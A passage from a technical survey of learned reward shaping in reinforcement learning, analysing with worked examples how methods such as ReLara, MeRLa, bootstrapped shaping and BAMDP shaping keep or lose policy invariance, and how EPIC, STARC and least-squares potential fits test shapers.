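ROSA did worse than plain PPO on six of the ten tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that shaping never lowers performance after some finite number of steps, unless that number is more steps than the whole training run. But the comparison may be unfair to ROSA, because Ma and colleagues don't report tuning its switching cost for each task.

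ReLara's advantage depends on the value of $\beta$ more than Ma and colleagues suggest when they call the method generally robust to such changes. On the cube task, the average return was 58.71 at the default value of 0.2, but 0.31 at 0.1 and 5.58 at 0.3. On the long crawl, it fell from 64.07 to 5.41 when they reduced $\beta$ to 0.1. On the four-legged robot's standing task, ReLara did best at 0.5.

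Another test returned the agent to the original objective by dropping the suggested rewards halfway through training, leaving only the task reward. This version scored lower than full ReLara on all ten tasks, but higher than a version that used the suggested rewards only in the second half. Because the scores are averages over all of training, they don't show which version ended with the best policy. Ma and colleagues expect a reward agent to be unnecessary, or even harmful, when the task reward is already dense and informative.

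### Later methods

*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from the same research group, removes the second agent. It estimates how often a state leads to success and uses random draws from that estimate as the shaping reward. The draws vary widely at first and less as data accumulate. The paper criticizes ReLara for relying on a black-box agent that needs more iterations to converge. ReLara still did better when a robot arm had to reach a random point, which the paper attributes to ReLara's use of the agent's actions. The newer method's shaping reward doesn't telescope either.

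Bahrpeyma notes that the teacher's auxiliary rewards in *Reward Training Wheels* are not built to satisfy the invariance condition either. On a physical robot, the method succeeded in all five trials, compared with two of five for expert-designed rewards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two were equally good, seven successes in ten trials would be split this way about one time in twelve.

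*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* keeps the potential form. A language model proposes a subgoal $g$ in words and scores each state by a bounded potential $\Phi(s,g)$, which gives the shaping reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

The potentials cancel as long as the subgoal stays the same. If the language model replaces $g$ with $g'$ when the agent reaches $s'$, the next move subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$ instead of $\Phi(s',g)$. Suppose $s'$ completes the old subgoal, so its potential is 1 for that subgoal but 0 for the new one. The agent then keeps a discounted bonus of 1. Using $\Phi(s',g')$ in the arrival term would restore the cancellation, in line with Devlin and Kudenko's pairing rule.

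## How an optimized shaper comes to change the objective

In most of the ways a learned shaper loses policy invariance, part of the shaping reward fails to cancel, and the remainder depends on what the agent does. For example, when a language model switches subgoals, the agent can keep a bonus that a later subtraction should have cancelled.

### Weights that vary from state to state

A shaping weight function can change the objective even when the shaping reward it multiplies is an exact potential difference. Take two states, A and B, with potentials 0 and 10, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Without the weight, moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 9 and moving back earns −10. The second reward arrives one step later, so it is discounted to −9, and the round trip earns a total of zero.

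Now suppose the learned weight is 1 in A and 0.2 in B. The move back costs only 2, and an agent that goes back and forth forever collects

$$\frac{9 - 0.9 \times 2}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{7.2}{0.19} \approx 37.9.$$

If the agent could instead end the episode from A for a task reward of 20, the shaped reward would favour the loop, whose true return is zero.

This happens only when the weight $w$ in B falls below about 0.58, because the loop is worth about $47.4(1-w)$ and leaving is worth 20. At $w = 0.6$ the agent should still leave, although the advantage of leaving has shrunk from 20 to about 1.

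The objective changes because the weight multiplies the difference between potentials. If it multiplied the potential instead, B would have a potential of 2, the two moves would earn 1.8 and −2, and the round trip would again earn nothing after discounting.

### Potentials left over at the end of an episode

A designer who writes a potential by hand can set it to zero wherever an episode ends, but a learned potential is not zero there by default, and Bahrpeyma notes that the condition has to be imposed explicitly. For example, Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show pairs of images to a small vision-language model, ask which is closer to a goal described in words, and train a network to give the preferred image a higher score. The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score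 would fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the score of a final state.

The potential is therefore zero in terminal states and, elsewhere, 0.9 times the network's score squashed to between 0 and 1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the total reward for the last step is still at least 0.1 after the agent loses its accumulated potential. The paper's pseudocode computes the potential from the raw score and makes no exception for terminal states. This is probably shorthand, but anyone who copied it literally would lose the guarantee.

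More training does not correct a nonzero terminal potential. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential acts like a set of initial values, which a learner normally corrects with experience. But the value of a terminal state is always zero and the learner never updates it, so a nonzero potential there acts like a wrong initial value that is never corrected. Müller and Kudenko derived the terminal rule from this connection in 2025.

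Some designers deliberately accept a changed objective. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks in which only the goal gives a reward. With a terminal potential of zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return from a given start, however close the agent came. The paper keeps nonzero terminal potentials so that failed episodes also provide information, and gives up the policy-invariance guarantee for faster learning.

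This also rewards near misses. Suppose the potential is 1 at the goal, 0.9 next to it and 0 far away, with no discounting. One policy reaches the goal in 50% of its episodes and otherwise ends far away. Another reaches it in 40% and otherwise ends next to it. Their true returns are 0.5 and 0.4. Adding the average final potential gives 1.0 for the first policy and 1.34 for the second, so the second scores higher under the shaped reward even though it fails more often.

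### Old and new potentials in replayed data

A potential that changes during training can be harmless while the agent acts and still cause trouble when the agent learns from stored moves. Suppose a program stores the departure term of each move when the move happens and later recomputes only the arrival term with the newest potential. The resulting reward is

$$\gamma\Phi_{\text{new}}(s') - \Phi_{\text{old}}(s) = \left[\gamma\Phi_{\text{new}}(s') - \Phi_{\text{new}}(s)\right] + \left[\Phi_{\text{new}}(s) - \Phi_{\text{old}}(s)\right].$$

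The first bracket is ordinary potential-based shaping. The second is an extra reward, added at every step, equal to how much the current state's potential has risen.

Even raising both potentials by 5 changes the best policy in the two-state example. The potentials go from 0 and 10 to 5 and 15, and the mismatched rewards for the two moves are 13.5 and −5.5. Looping forever is then worth 45, while leaving from A is still worth 20. The outputs of a network trained on comparisons could drift by such a constant between updates without changing its training loss.

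Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from relabelling, in which the program recomputes both terms with the current potential. With relabelling, the moves earn 8.5 and −10.5, looping is worth −5 and leaving is worth 15. Leaving is therefore better by 20, as in the task. As with Zou and colleagues' adapting potential, the values the agent has to learn keep changing, but its objective stays the same.

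Müller and Kudenko's algorithm recomputes the shaping rewards in its replay buffer after each update of the potential, and they justify this by citing Devlin and Kudenko's theorem about changing potentials. Bahrpeyma objects that their description does not make clear whether the program recomputes both terms of each shaping reward. The natural reading is that it does. In that case, the original theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell applies to each version of the potential, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem is the wrong one to cite.

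Leaving both terms as they were is not entirely safe either. The stored rewards cancel along the trajectory that produced them, but a batch of replayed moves mixes trajectories from different periods. The average shaping reward is still a difference in the average potential if every kind of move comes from the same mixture of periods, but the mixtures can differ. In an extreme case, all stored moves from A to B date from when B had a potential of 10, and all moves back date from after it had fallen to 2. The stored rewards are then 9 and −2, the same as in the weighted loop. The problem fades once the potential settles and old moves leave the buffer. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which storage policy works best.

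### Potentials computed from the learner's own estimates

The optimal value function is an attractive potential, but a learner doesn't have it. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, substitute the learner's current estimate. At every update, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = \eta\max_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is a single number that sets the strength of the shaping. The potential now depends on the learner, and the learner trains on rewards that depend on the potential.

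For a table of values, they prove that this process converges if $\eta$ lies between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The table ends at

$$Q(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}V^*(s),$$

which differs from the optimal values by an amount that is the same for every action in a state. The best actions are therefore unchanged.

The upper limit is very strict. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 0.005, whereas the best overall results in their Atari experiments came with $\eta$ near 2, some 400 times as high. A loop between two states shows what can happen beyond the limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is 0.053. Take $\eta = 0.2$, and suppose the estimate for A is 1 too high and the estimate for B is 1 too low. If moving to the other state is the only action, a full update replaces the error in A by

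$$-0.2 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1.2 \times (-1) = -1.28.$$

The error in B becomes +1.28. Each further update flips the signs and multiplies the errors by 1.28, so the estimates diverge.

Smaller updates prevent this. If the learner moves each estimate only a tenth of the way to its target, the errors in the example shrink by about 23% per update. This may explain why a large $\eta$ worked on Atari, where the learner was a neural network that changed slowly. Adamczyk and colleagues report gains of more than 10% in 21 of 40 games and losses in 6, but they chose the best of six nonzero values of $\eta$ for each game after seeing the scores.

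Divergence of this kind is a failure of learning. At any moment, the shaping reward is a difference of potentials, so the best policy under the shaped reward is also the best policy for the task. The objective changes, however, if an optimizer compares policies that each carry their own potential. When the potential $\Phi_\theta$ depends on the policy's parameters, the shaped return is still the true return minus the average potential of the start state, but that average now varies with the policy. If each policy's potential is twice its own value function, a policy with a true return of 10 has a shaped return of −10, and a policy with a true return of 5 has −5. A search that kept the policies with the highest shaped returns would keep the worst ones. A program that differentiates the shaped return and lets the gradient pass through $\Phi_\theta$ optimizes the same altered objective. Ordinary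 Q-learning avoids this by treating the reward as a constant during each update.

Such dependence can go unnoticed in proofs too. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) refuted a published claim that an action-dependent potential learned alongside the agent is safe as long as it starts at zero. The agent's values still contain the current potential, which has moved away from zero during learning.

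### A penalty in place of a constraint

Another approach lets the outer optimizer choose any shaping reward but penalizes departures from the potential form. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) applies this approach to language models. In the usual training method, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and gives each new response a single score. The language model trains to maximize this score minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.

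Chu's method, MeRLa, adds a learned term to the score. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is

$$\hat R(x,y) = R(x,y) + \alpha S(x,y),$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. A small network computes $S$ from numerical summaries of the prompt and the response. The summaries come from a frozen copy of the reference model, so $S$ does not depend on the changing parameters of the model in training. When Chu took them from the changing model instead, the main benchmark score fell from 90.8% to 87.1%.

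To preserve the optimal policy, $S$ is supposed to be a sum of potential differences over the tokens of the response:

$$S(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\gamma\varphi(x, y_{\le t}) - \varphi(x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\varphi$ is the potential of a partly written response, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $y_{\le t}$ includes that token.

The network learns $S$ on 64 auxiliary tasks by minimizing the sum of three losses. The task loss is low when the shaped reward ranks preferred responses above rejected ones. The entropy loss encourages the shaped rewards to spread out. The *conservation loss* is the mean squared difference between $S$ and the closest function of the form above, and has a weight of 0.1 in the sum. Chu describes the method as bilevel, with language-model training at the inner level, but the printed algorithm trains no language model in this phase. It fits $S$ to stored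 pairs of responses and then freezes it.

The table shows strong results, averaged over three runs with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. AlpacaEval is a win rate judged by another language model, MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten, and the last two columns give accuracy on mathematics problems and on following checkable instructions.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench | MATH (%) | IFEval (%) |
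|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.6 | 7.95 | 38.7 | 68.9 |
| GRPO | 84.3 | 8.58 | 44.5 | 74.8 |
| DAPO | 86.9 | 8.81 | 47.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO with MeRLa | 90.8 | 9.14 | 53.4 | 81.2 |

GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and DAPO refines this method. MeRLa also raised PPO's AlpacaEval score to 85.2% and DAPO's to 90.8%.

Chu reports a conservation loss of 0.0034 at the end of meta-learning. This is an average of squared differences, so the typical difference is its square root, about 0.058, or 0.0175 after multiplication by $\alpha$. Chu concludes that the shaping can change the ranking of responses by at most 0.001, which would be negligible, but the typical difference is already larger than that. An average also doesn't limit the difference for individual responses, and training moves the language model toward whichever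 responses $S$ overrates.

Differences of this size matter because the penalty for leaving the reference model is weak. For the objective as printed, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \beta = 0.004.$$

An extra reward of 0.0175 for one response multiplies its odds relative to another by about 80. Even Chu's figure of 0.001 would raise those odds by 28%.

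This type of penalty almost never eliminates the departure from the potential form. Suppose a departure of size $d$ reduces the other losses by $gd$ and adds $0.1d^2$ to the total. The optimizer settles at $d = 5g$, which is zero only if the departure brings no benefit.

### MeRLa's invariance theorem

The conservation loss would be a reasonable safeguard if reducing it to zero gave policy invariance. Chu's theorem states that it does, for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. According to the proof sketch, the potentials cancel except at the start and the end, and the remainder does not depend on the policy.

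The cancellation is easiest to check at $\gamma = 1$, which lies just outside the theorem's range. The sum is then

$$S(x,y) = \varphi(x,y) - \varphi(x,\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for an empty response. The second term depends only on the prompt. The first is the potential of the finished response, and the finished response is exactly what the policy chooses. Suppose two responses have base rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and $S$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the shaped rewards are 0.6 and 0.8, and the order has reversed. This is the terminal potential again, in a setting where every response ends in its own terminal state.

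For $\gamma$ below 1, the potentials in the middle do not cancel either. Devlin and Kudenko's sum discounts each step's shaping reward by a further factor of $\gamma$, but Chu's does not. Writing $\varphi_t$ for the potential after $t$ tokens gives

$$S = \gamma\varphi_n - \varphi_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\varphi_t.$$

The remainder now includes the potential of every partial response, so setting the potential of finished responses to zero would not remove it. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and every unfinished response has a potential of 1, a 200-token response gets a shaped reward 0.3 lower than an equally good 100-token response. With negative potentials, the longer response would get the higher shaped reward.

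The conservation loss is also a poor measure of safety, because *any* function of the finished response has the form that Chu requires. If $\varphi$ is zero for every unfinished response and $S(x,y)/\gamma$ for the finished one, all terms of the sum vanish except the last, which equals $S(x,y)$. A sufficiently flexible projection would therefore return $S$, and the conservation loss would be zero for every shaping reward, including one that reverses all the rankings. Chu's measured loss is above zero, so the projection presumably uses a restricted set of potentials, but a low loss is still weak evidence of invariance. Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only at zero conservation loss, but it doesn't hold even then.

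Adding the missing terminal condition would leave MeRLa's shaping with no effect under GRPO. At $\gamma = 1$, with $\varphi(x,y) = 0$ for every finished response, $S$ equals $-\varphi(x,\varnothing)$, which is the same for all responses to a prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so this constant cancels and training proceeds exactly as it would without shaping. If the improvement from 84.3% to 90.8% comes from the shaping, it must come from the part of $S$ that differs between responses, which is the part that changes the objective.

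The new objective may still be better than the old one. $R$ is only a learned approximation of what people prefer, and the task loss trains $R + \alpha S$ on preferences, as one would train a reward model. MeRLa is best understood as a correction to the reward model, and the benchmark scores suggest that the correction helps. Bahrpeyma similarly notes that training from human preferences has no known true reward whose optimal policies an invariance theorem could preserve. The appropriate test is therefore to have an independent judge evaluate the responses. For the same reason, Chu cannot use invariance to support the further claim that adding the shaping never lowers performance, whatever the base reward. Even if an invariance theorem applied, it would not imply this, since a valid potential can slow learning.

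### Dividing a fixed reward among tokens

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* also gives a language model feedback on individual tokens, but it keeps the total for each response fixed. The program converts the tokens' explanation scores into positive shares that sum to 1 and gives each token its share of the response's reward. Bayesian optimization sets how much of the reward to divide this way, and the rest stays on the last token.

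The paper's own small example is the text "I like apples", with a reward of 2.1 and explanation scores of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17 for its three words. Suppose the program divides 80% of the reward:

| | I | like | apples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Share of the divided part | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1 |
| New reward | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 2.10 |

The response earns 2.1 in total whatever the outer level chooses. Because the paper uses $\gamma = 1$, no choice changes the return of any response. The outer level can therefore search all its options without changing the best policy, with or without a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

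This argument is stronger than the paper's proof. The proof treats the sum of the explanation scores so far as a potential but never sets it to zero at the end of the response. The leftover term happens to be harmless because a finished response's scores add up to roughly its reward, so the term widens the differences in reward between responses without changing their order. The explanation scores also depend on the complete response, so their running sum is not a function of only the text written so far, whereas an ordinary potential would be.

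The result requires $\gamma = 1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 on the first token counts for 1, but the same reward on the hundredth token counts for 0.37. The method would then favour responses whose important words come early.

### A changed optimum and a changed path

The choice of weights still mattered even though the optimum stayed fixed. On a dataset of helpful dialogues, responses after ordinary training had an average reward of 5.94. Dividing the reward according to a combination of two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, raised this to 6.58, while adding a third source of scores lowered it to 5.74. Because all these versions have the same optimal policies, the differences, if they are more than noise, come from how far training had progressed and what route it had taken. The search for weights was short, with 25 trials of 80 examples each, and the paper suggests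 that it explored too little. A better search with the same three sources would have improved on 5.74, because it could have given the third a weight of zero.

An agent's score therefore does not show whether the shaping has changed the objective. In the weighted loop between A and B, an agent can score well early in training even though the objective has changed. At that stage it may have learned that leaving A earns 20 and that moving to B earns 9, but not what happens after B. It therefore leaves, and its true return is 20. Once it has learned that moving back to A loses only 2, it values one round trip before leaving at $7.2 + 0.81 \times 20 = 23.4$, which is more than the 20 for leaving at once. The same comparison applies each time it returns to A, so the fully trained agent never leaves, and its true return is zero.

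The looping agent fails because it finds the optimum of its shaped reward, so more training makes the failure more likely. When shaping changes only how an agent learns, and not which behavior is optimal, more training can correct the failure. Agents trained with a straight-line potential often died in lava early on, but dying was never optimal in their task, so a learner capable of finding the optimum would eventually stop dying.

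## Enforcing the potential form and testing for it

The simplest way to keep an optimizer from creating such a loop is to let it adjust only the potential. A designer who already has another kind of shaper can fit a potential to its rewards and examine what the fit leaves unexplained.

### Building the form in

Let the outer level train a network $g_\eta(s)$, and let fixed code turn its output into a shaping reward:

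$$\Phi_\eta(s) = (1-e)\,g_\eta(s), \qquad F = \gamma\Phi_\eta(s') - \Phi_\eta(s)$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the episode stops in $s$ and 0 otherwise. The environment has to supply $e$ as a signal, because the same state may end one episode and not another. If the designer also wants a learned weight, it should go inside $\Phi$, where it cannot let the agent gain net shaping reward by leaving a state and returning to it.

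If the agent learns from fresh episodes while $\Phi$ changes, the program should follow Devlin and Kudenko's rule and save each state's potential when the agent reaches it. If the agent learns from a replay buffer, the buffer should store task rewards without shaping rewards, and the program should compute both potentials in the shaping reward with the current network at each update. In both cases, the policy update must treat the shaping reward as a constant.

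Later processing of the rewards can still break the potential form. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalization among the features of modern training programs that determine whether a guarantee still holds. Suppose a program divides rewards by a running estimate of their size, and this estimate doubles between two moves that should earn 9 and −10. The agent then receives 9 and −5, for a total of 4 instead of −1. Clipping the rewards causes the same kind of problem, but clipping the potential before the subtraction is harmless.

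A quick check catches most such mistakes. If episodes begin in the same state with the same starting version of the potential, their discounted shaping rewards must sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, however the agent behaves. Running this check on a few random episodes would have revealed the leak at ROSA's switch.

This construction removes the freedom that made the learned rewards of Singh and colleagues useful. The outer level can no longer compensate for errors in a planner's model, and it gets no gradient from a score that measures only performance after full training.

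### Knowing something about the environment

A designer might be able to relax the restriction by using knowledge of the environment. The necessity proof of Ng, Harada and Russell allows any state to lead to any other, but in a grid world nobody expects the agent to jump across the map.

*Calculus on MDPs* shows that knowing which moves might be possible usually doesn't widen the choice of safe shaping rewards. Let a graph have an arrow for every such move, and call a shaping reward safe if it is safe for every task reward and all transition probabilities that use only these arrows. If the graph allows a different action for each of any two states that a state has arrows to, the only safe shaping rewards are still differences of a bounded potential. For example, a designer who knows the grid but not where the walls are is still limited to these rewards.

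Knowing the exact transition probabilities helps a little. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically in one known environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by adding a potential difference, multiplying by a positive constant, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average reward for any state and action. For example, if an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, a bonus of 1 for reaching X and a penalty of 1 for reaching Y cancel on average. If the probabilities change, the two no longer cancel, and adding them is no longer harmless.

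### Fitting a potential to an existing shaper

To test a shaping reward $F$, choose the potential that minimizes

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} w(s,a,s')\left[F(s,a,s') - \left(\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right)\right]^2,$$

where the weights $w$ are positive and the sum covers every possible move. The bracket is the residual. With finitely many states this is an ordinary least-squares problem.

*Calculus on MDPs* gives the residual a geometric meaning. It treats $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as a discounted gradient, like the slope of a landscape with height $\Phi$. Any reward function splits uniquely into such a gradient and a remainder orthogonal to it. The residual is the remainder for $F$, and it is the smallest reward, measured in weighted squares, that potential-based shaping can reach from $F$. Since the gradient part cannot affect the ranking of policies, the task reward $R$ plus the residual has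 the same optimal policies as $R + F$. A residual of zero on every move therefore gives policy invariance.

The loop between A and B, in which the weight of 0.2 turned the rewards into 9 and −2, shows how easily the test can go wrong. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two moves alone give

$$0.9\,\Phi(B) - \Phi(A) = 9, \qquad 0.9\,\Phi(A) - \Phi(B) = -2.$$

The two equations in two unknowns have an exact solution, $\Phi(A) \approx -37.9$ and $\Phi(B) \approx -32.1$. The residual is zero, so the shaper appears to be safe. The fitted value for A is the negative of the total shaping reward from the loop, 37.9. An agent that can only loop collects this total under every policy, so the shaping does no harm.

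The exit from A exposes the problem. With a terminal potential of zero, these potentials require a shaping reward of $0 - (-37.9) = +37.9$ for leaving, but the shaper gives 0. No other choice of potentials removes the conflict. Fitting all three moves with equal weights gives $\Phi(A) \approx -0.74$ and $\Phi(B) \approx 4.84$:

| Move | Shaping reward | Potential difference | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
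| A to B | 9 | 5.10 | 3.90 |
| B to A | −2 | −5.51 | 3.51 |
| A to exit | 0 | 0.74 | −0.74 |

The residuals of the endless loop have a discounted sum of 37.15, and the exit's residual is −0.74. The difference is the same 37.9 by which the original shaping reward favoured looping. The largest residuals are on the loop's moves, although the exit was needed to reveal them.

The fit must hold the terminal potential fixed. If the program treats the exit as one more state with a free potential, it will set that potential to −42.1 and match all three rewards with zero residual. *Calculus on MDPs* models the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves. If staying there earns nothing, then $\gamma\Phi - \Phi = 0$, so the potential must be zero when $\gamma$ is below 1. MeRLa's conservation penalty leaves the potential of finished responses free, so it can miss the same error.

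*Calculus on MDPs* also gives a local test that needs no fitting. The test compares two routes of two moves each with the same start and end, such as right then up and up then right on a grid. Potential-based shaping must give both routes the same discounted total. If any two moves out of a state can each be followed by one more move that brings them to the same state, passing this test everywhere proves that the reward is a potential difference. In the A–B example, the route through B and the route through the exit never meet, so the local test would detect no problem.

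### Why the average residual can mislead

Suppose the moves used for the fit come from a fully trained agent, which almost never leaves the loop. If one recorded move in 100,000 is an exit and the rest are split evenly between the loop's two moves, the root-mean-square residual falls from 3.06 to 0.12, but the loop's unfair advantage over leaving is still 37.9. Nearly all of the error is now on the exit, whose residual of −37.9 has little effect on the average because exits are so rare.

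Small residuals can also accumulate. The earlier bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for small shaping rewards applies to residuals too, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gap between two policies' returns can change by up to 2. The bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is the largest residual over every move that any policy could make. An average over recorded moves gives no such limit, and, as with MeRLa, training steers the agent toward moves that the shaper rewards too much. Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to checking a learned reward on a test set, because optimizing the reward changes which situations occur.

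If a program cannot enumerate the states, sparse data can make the fit too good. On a single trajectory of 1,000 moves through 1,001 different states, a potential can fit any shaping reward exactly, because each move reaches a new state whose potential can be adjusted to match the reward. The data have to include states that the agent left in several ways and routes that meet again, and the designer should check the fitted potential on moves that were not used to fit it. Even then, a large residual may only mean that the network chosen for $\Phi$ is too simple. In practice, the test is better at finding violations than at ruling them out, which takes much more coverage than ordinary training provides.

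### Distances that ignore potentials

A related approach compares the shaped reward $R + F$ directly with the task reward $R$. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this called EPIC. They wanted to compare rewards without training an agent, partly because a trained agent can behave well even when the learned reward is wrong. If people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third, the agent still goes to A, and the error appears only when A becomes unreachable.

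EPIC first replaces each reward function by a standard version. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving $s$ with a randomly drawn action and next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The replacement is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar m\right).$$

Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers both $R(s,a,s')$ and $m(s)$ by 1, so the change cancels, and the same happens for $s'$. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of moves. It lies between 0 and 1. It also ignores positive scaling, which is an advantage over fitting a potential to $F$ alone, since that test would report a violation for the harmless choice $F = R$. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that such a measure has to be a pseudometric, a distance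 that can be zero between two different functions.

A small distance does come with a bound. If an agent follows the best policy for $R + F$, its loss of true return is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\,R+F).$$

The coverage constant $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, no move is more than $K$ times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as it is in the distribution used for the comparison. A move that the new policy makes constantly but that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the comparison raises $K$ to about 100,000. Sampling all moves uniformly avoids the most extreme values, but for 100 states and 4 actions Gleave and colleagues can then guarantee only that $K$ is at most 40,000. With that value and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying the distance would be 64 million times the size of the reward.

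The random states also create a practical problem, because a randomly drawn next state may not be reachable from $s$, and EPIC then evaluates the shaping reward on a move that never occurs. Gleave and colleagues include such moves deliberately, since they might be possible in another environment. But a learned shaper has not been trained on them, and its values there are inaccurate, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). That paper's alternative, DARD, draws next states from the environment's own transition probabilities. According to *Calculus on MDPs*, DARD still uses some moves outside the data and can also change a reward by more than a potential difference. The least-squares remainder avoids both problems.

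Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's bound is too weak because it covers only optimal policies. Their own distances, which they call STARC metrics, limit the worst-case loss from above and below for every pair of policies, but require the transition probabilities. One of their standard forms suggests a convenient test for shapers. Pick any fixed policy $\pi$ and pretend that $F$ is the whole reward. Then compute

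$$A_F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[F(s,a,s') + \gamma V_F^\pi(s')\right] - V_F^\pi(s),$$

the amount by which each action beats the policy's average. If this is zero for every state and action, then $F$ is a potential difference, up to harmless movements of reward between next states, and $-V_F^\pi$ is the potential. In the A–B example, let the policy in A leave half the time. Moving to B is then worth 12.1 in shaping rewards and leaving is worth 0, so the advantages are +6.05 and −6.05. In B there is only one action, and its advantage is zero. The test points to A, where the agent has a choice that the shaper distorts. Standard value-learning programs can estimate these numbers, though with errors of their own.

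### Potentials that depend on the whole history

The discussion so far concerns rewards for an agent that learns one task. In meta-reinforcement learning, the outer level trains the learning algorithm itself, and one may want to shape the reward that the outer level optimizes. A useful shaping reward might depend on the agent's whole history of observations, for example through the number of places it has explored.

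Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the theorem to this case. They treat the agent's entire history $h_t$ of states, actions and task rewards as the state of a larger decision process, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent starts with a known distribution of possible tasks, and its history determines how likely each task now is. A learning algorithm is then simply a policy in this larger process. The shaping reward is

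$$F(h_t) = \gamma\varphi(h_t) - \varphi(h_{t-1}).$$

The sum telescopes as before. The history includes task rewards, so the shaping rewards must stay out of it, or they would change what the agent knows. Lidayan and colleagues therefore give the shaping rewards only to the outer level. They prove that this form always preserves the optimal algorithm and that any other history-based reward changes it in some setting.

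The theorem guarantees that shaping with $\varphi$ preserves the *Bayes-optimal learning algorithm*, the one with the highest expected discounted task reward over the agent's lifetime, averaged over the distribution of tasks. It doesn't guarantee that the agent ends up with the best policy in every task. In the paper's example, a caterpillar on a weed can eat for a certain reward of 21 or take a penalty of 5 to visit a bush that has better food one time in ten. If the discount factor is low, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never visits the bush, even when the better food is there, and shaping doesn't change that decision.

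Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea on slot machines with two arms, one paying with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. The agent had ten pulls and didn't know which arm was which. The potential was the number of times it had pulled whichever arm paid first. Across ten runs, this potential helped the outer level find a good strategy sooner and still reach the optimal one. When they used the same count directly as a reward, the outer level settled on agents that stuck with whichever arm paid first, even if it was the worse arm.

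With such a short lifetime, the potential left over at the end can matter. Lidayan and colleagues bound the resulting loss by $2\gamma^k\varphi_{\max}$ for a lifetime of $k$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten pulls and a potential of up to 10, the bound is about 18, which is more than the agent could earn. An exact guarantee requires $\varphi$ to be zero after the last pull.

When an agent learns a single task over many episodes, resetting $\varphi$ to zero after every episode would be safe but would cancel the shaping reward for discoveries that are still useful. Lidayan and colleagues propose a potential that never decreases and has an upper limit, such as the greatest distance uphill that the car in Mountain Car has ever reached. Because of the limit, the potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on it can give no policy more than a tiny advantage. Agents trained with this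 potential learned to reach the goal sooner than unshaped ones. Using the car's current displacement as an ordinary potential did not help, and using it as a direct reward taught the agent to avoid the goal.

This guarantee is weaker than the original because it holds only approximately, and only after an unknown amount of training. If episodes vary in length, discounting adds another leftover term. A potential that has settled at $c$ contributes $\gamma^N c - c$ to an episode of $N$ steps, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode of 100 steps gets $0.23c$ more than one of 200. This happens to reward the right behavior in Mountain Car, where the agent should finish early, but it would not in a task where the agent should survive.

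### Inferred rewards when the dynamics change

A potential term that doesn't change the agent's behaviour can still mislead an outer optimizer. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* studies an outer optimizer that changes the environment, for example a building's insulation, while an agent with an unknown reward controls the heating. The optimizer infers the agent's reward from its behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). But behaviour in a single environment is not enough to distinguish the true reward from the same reward plus a potential difference.

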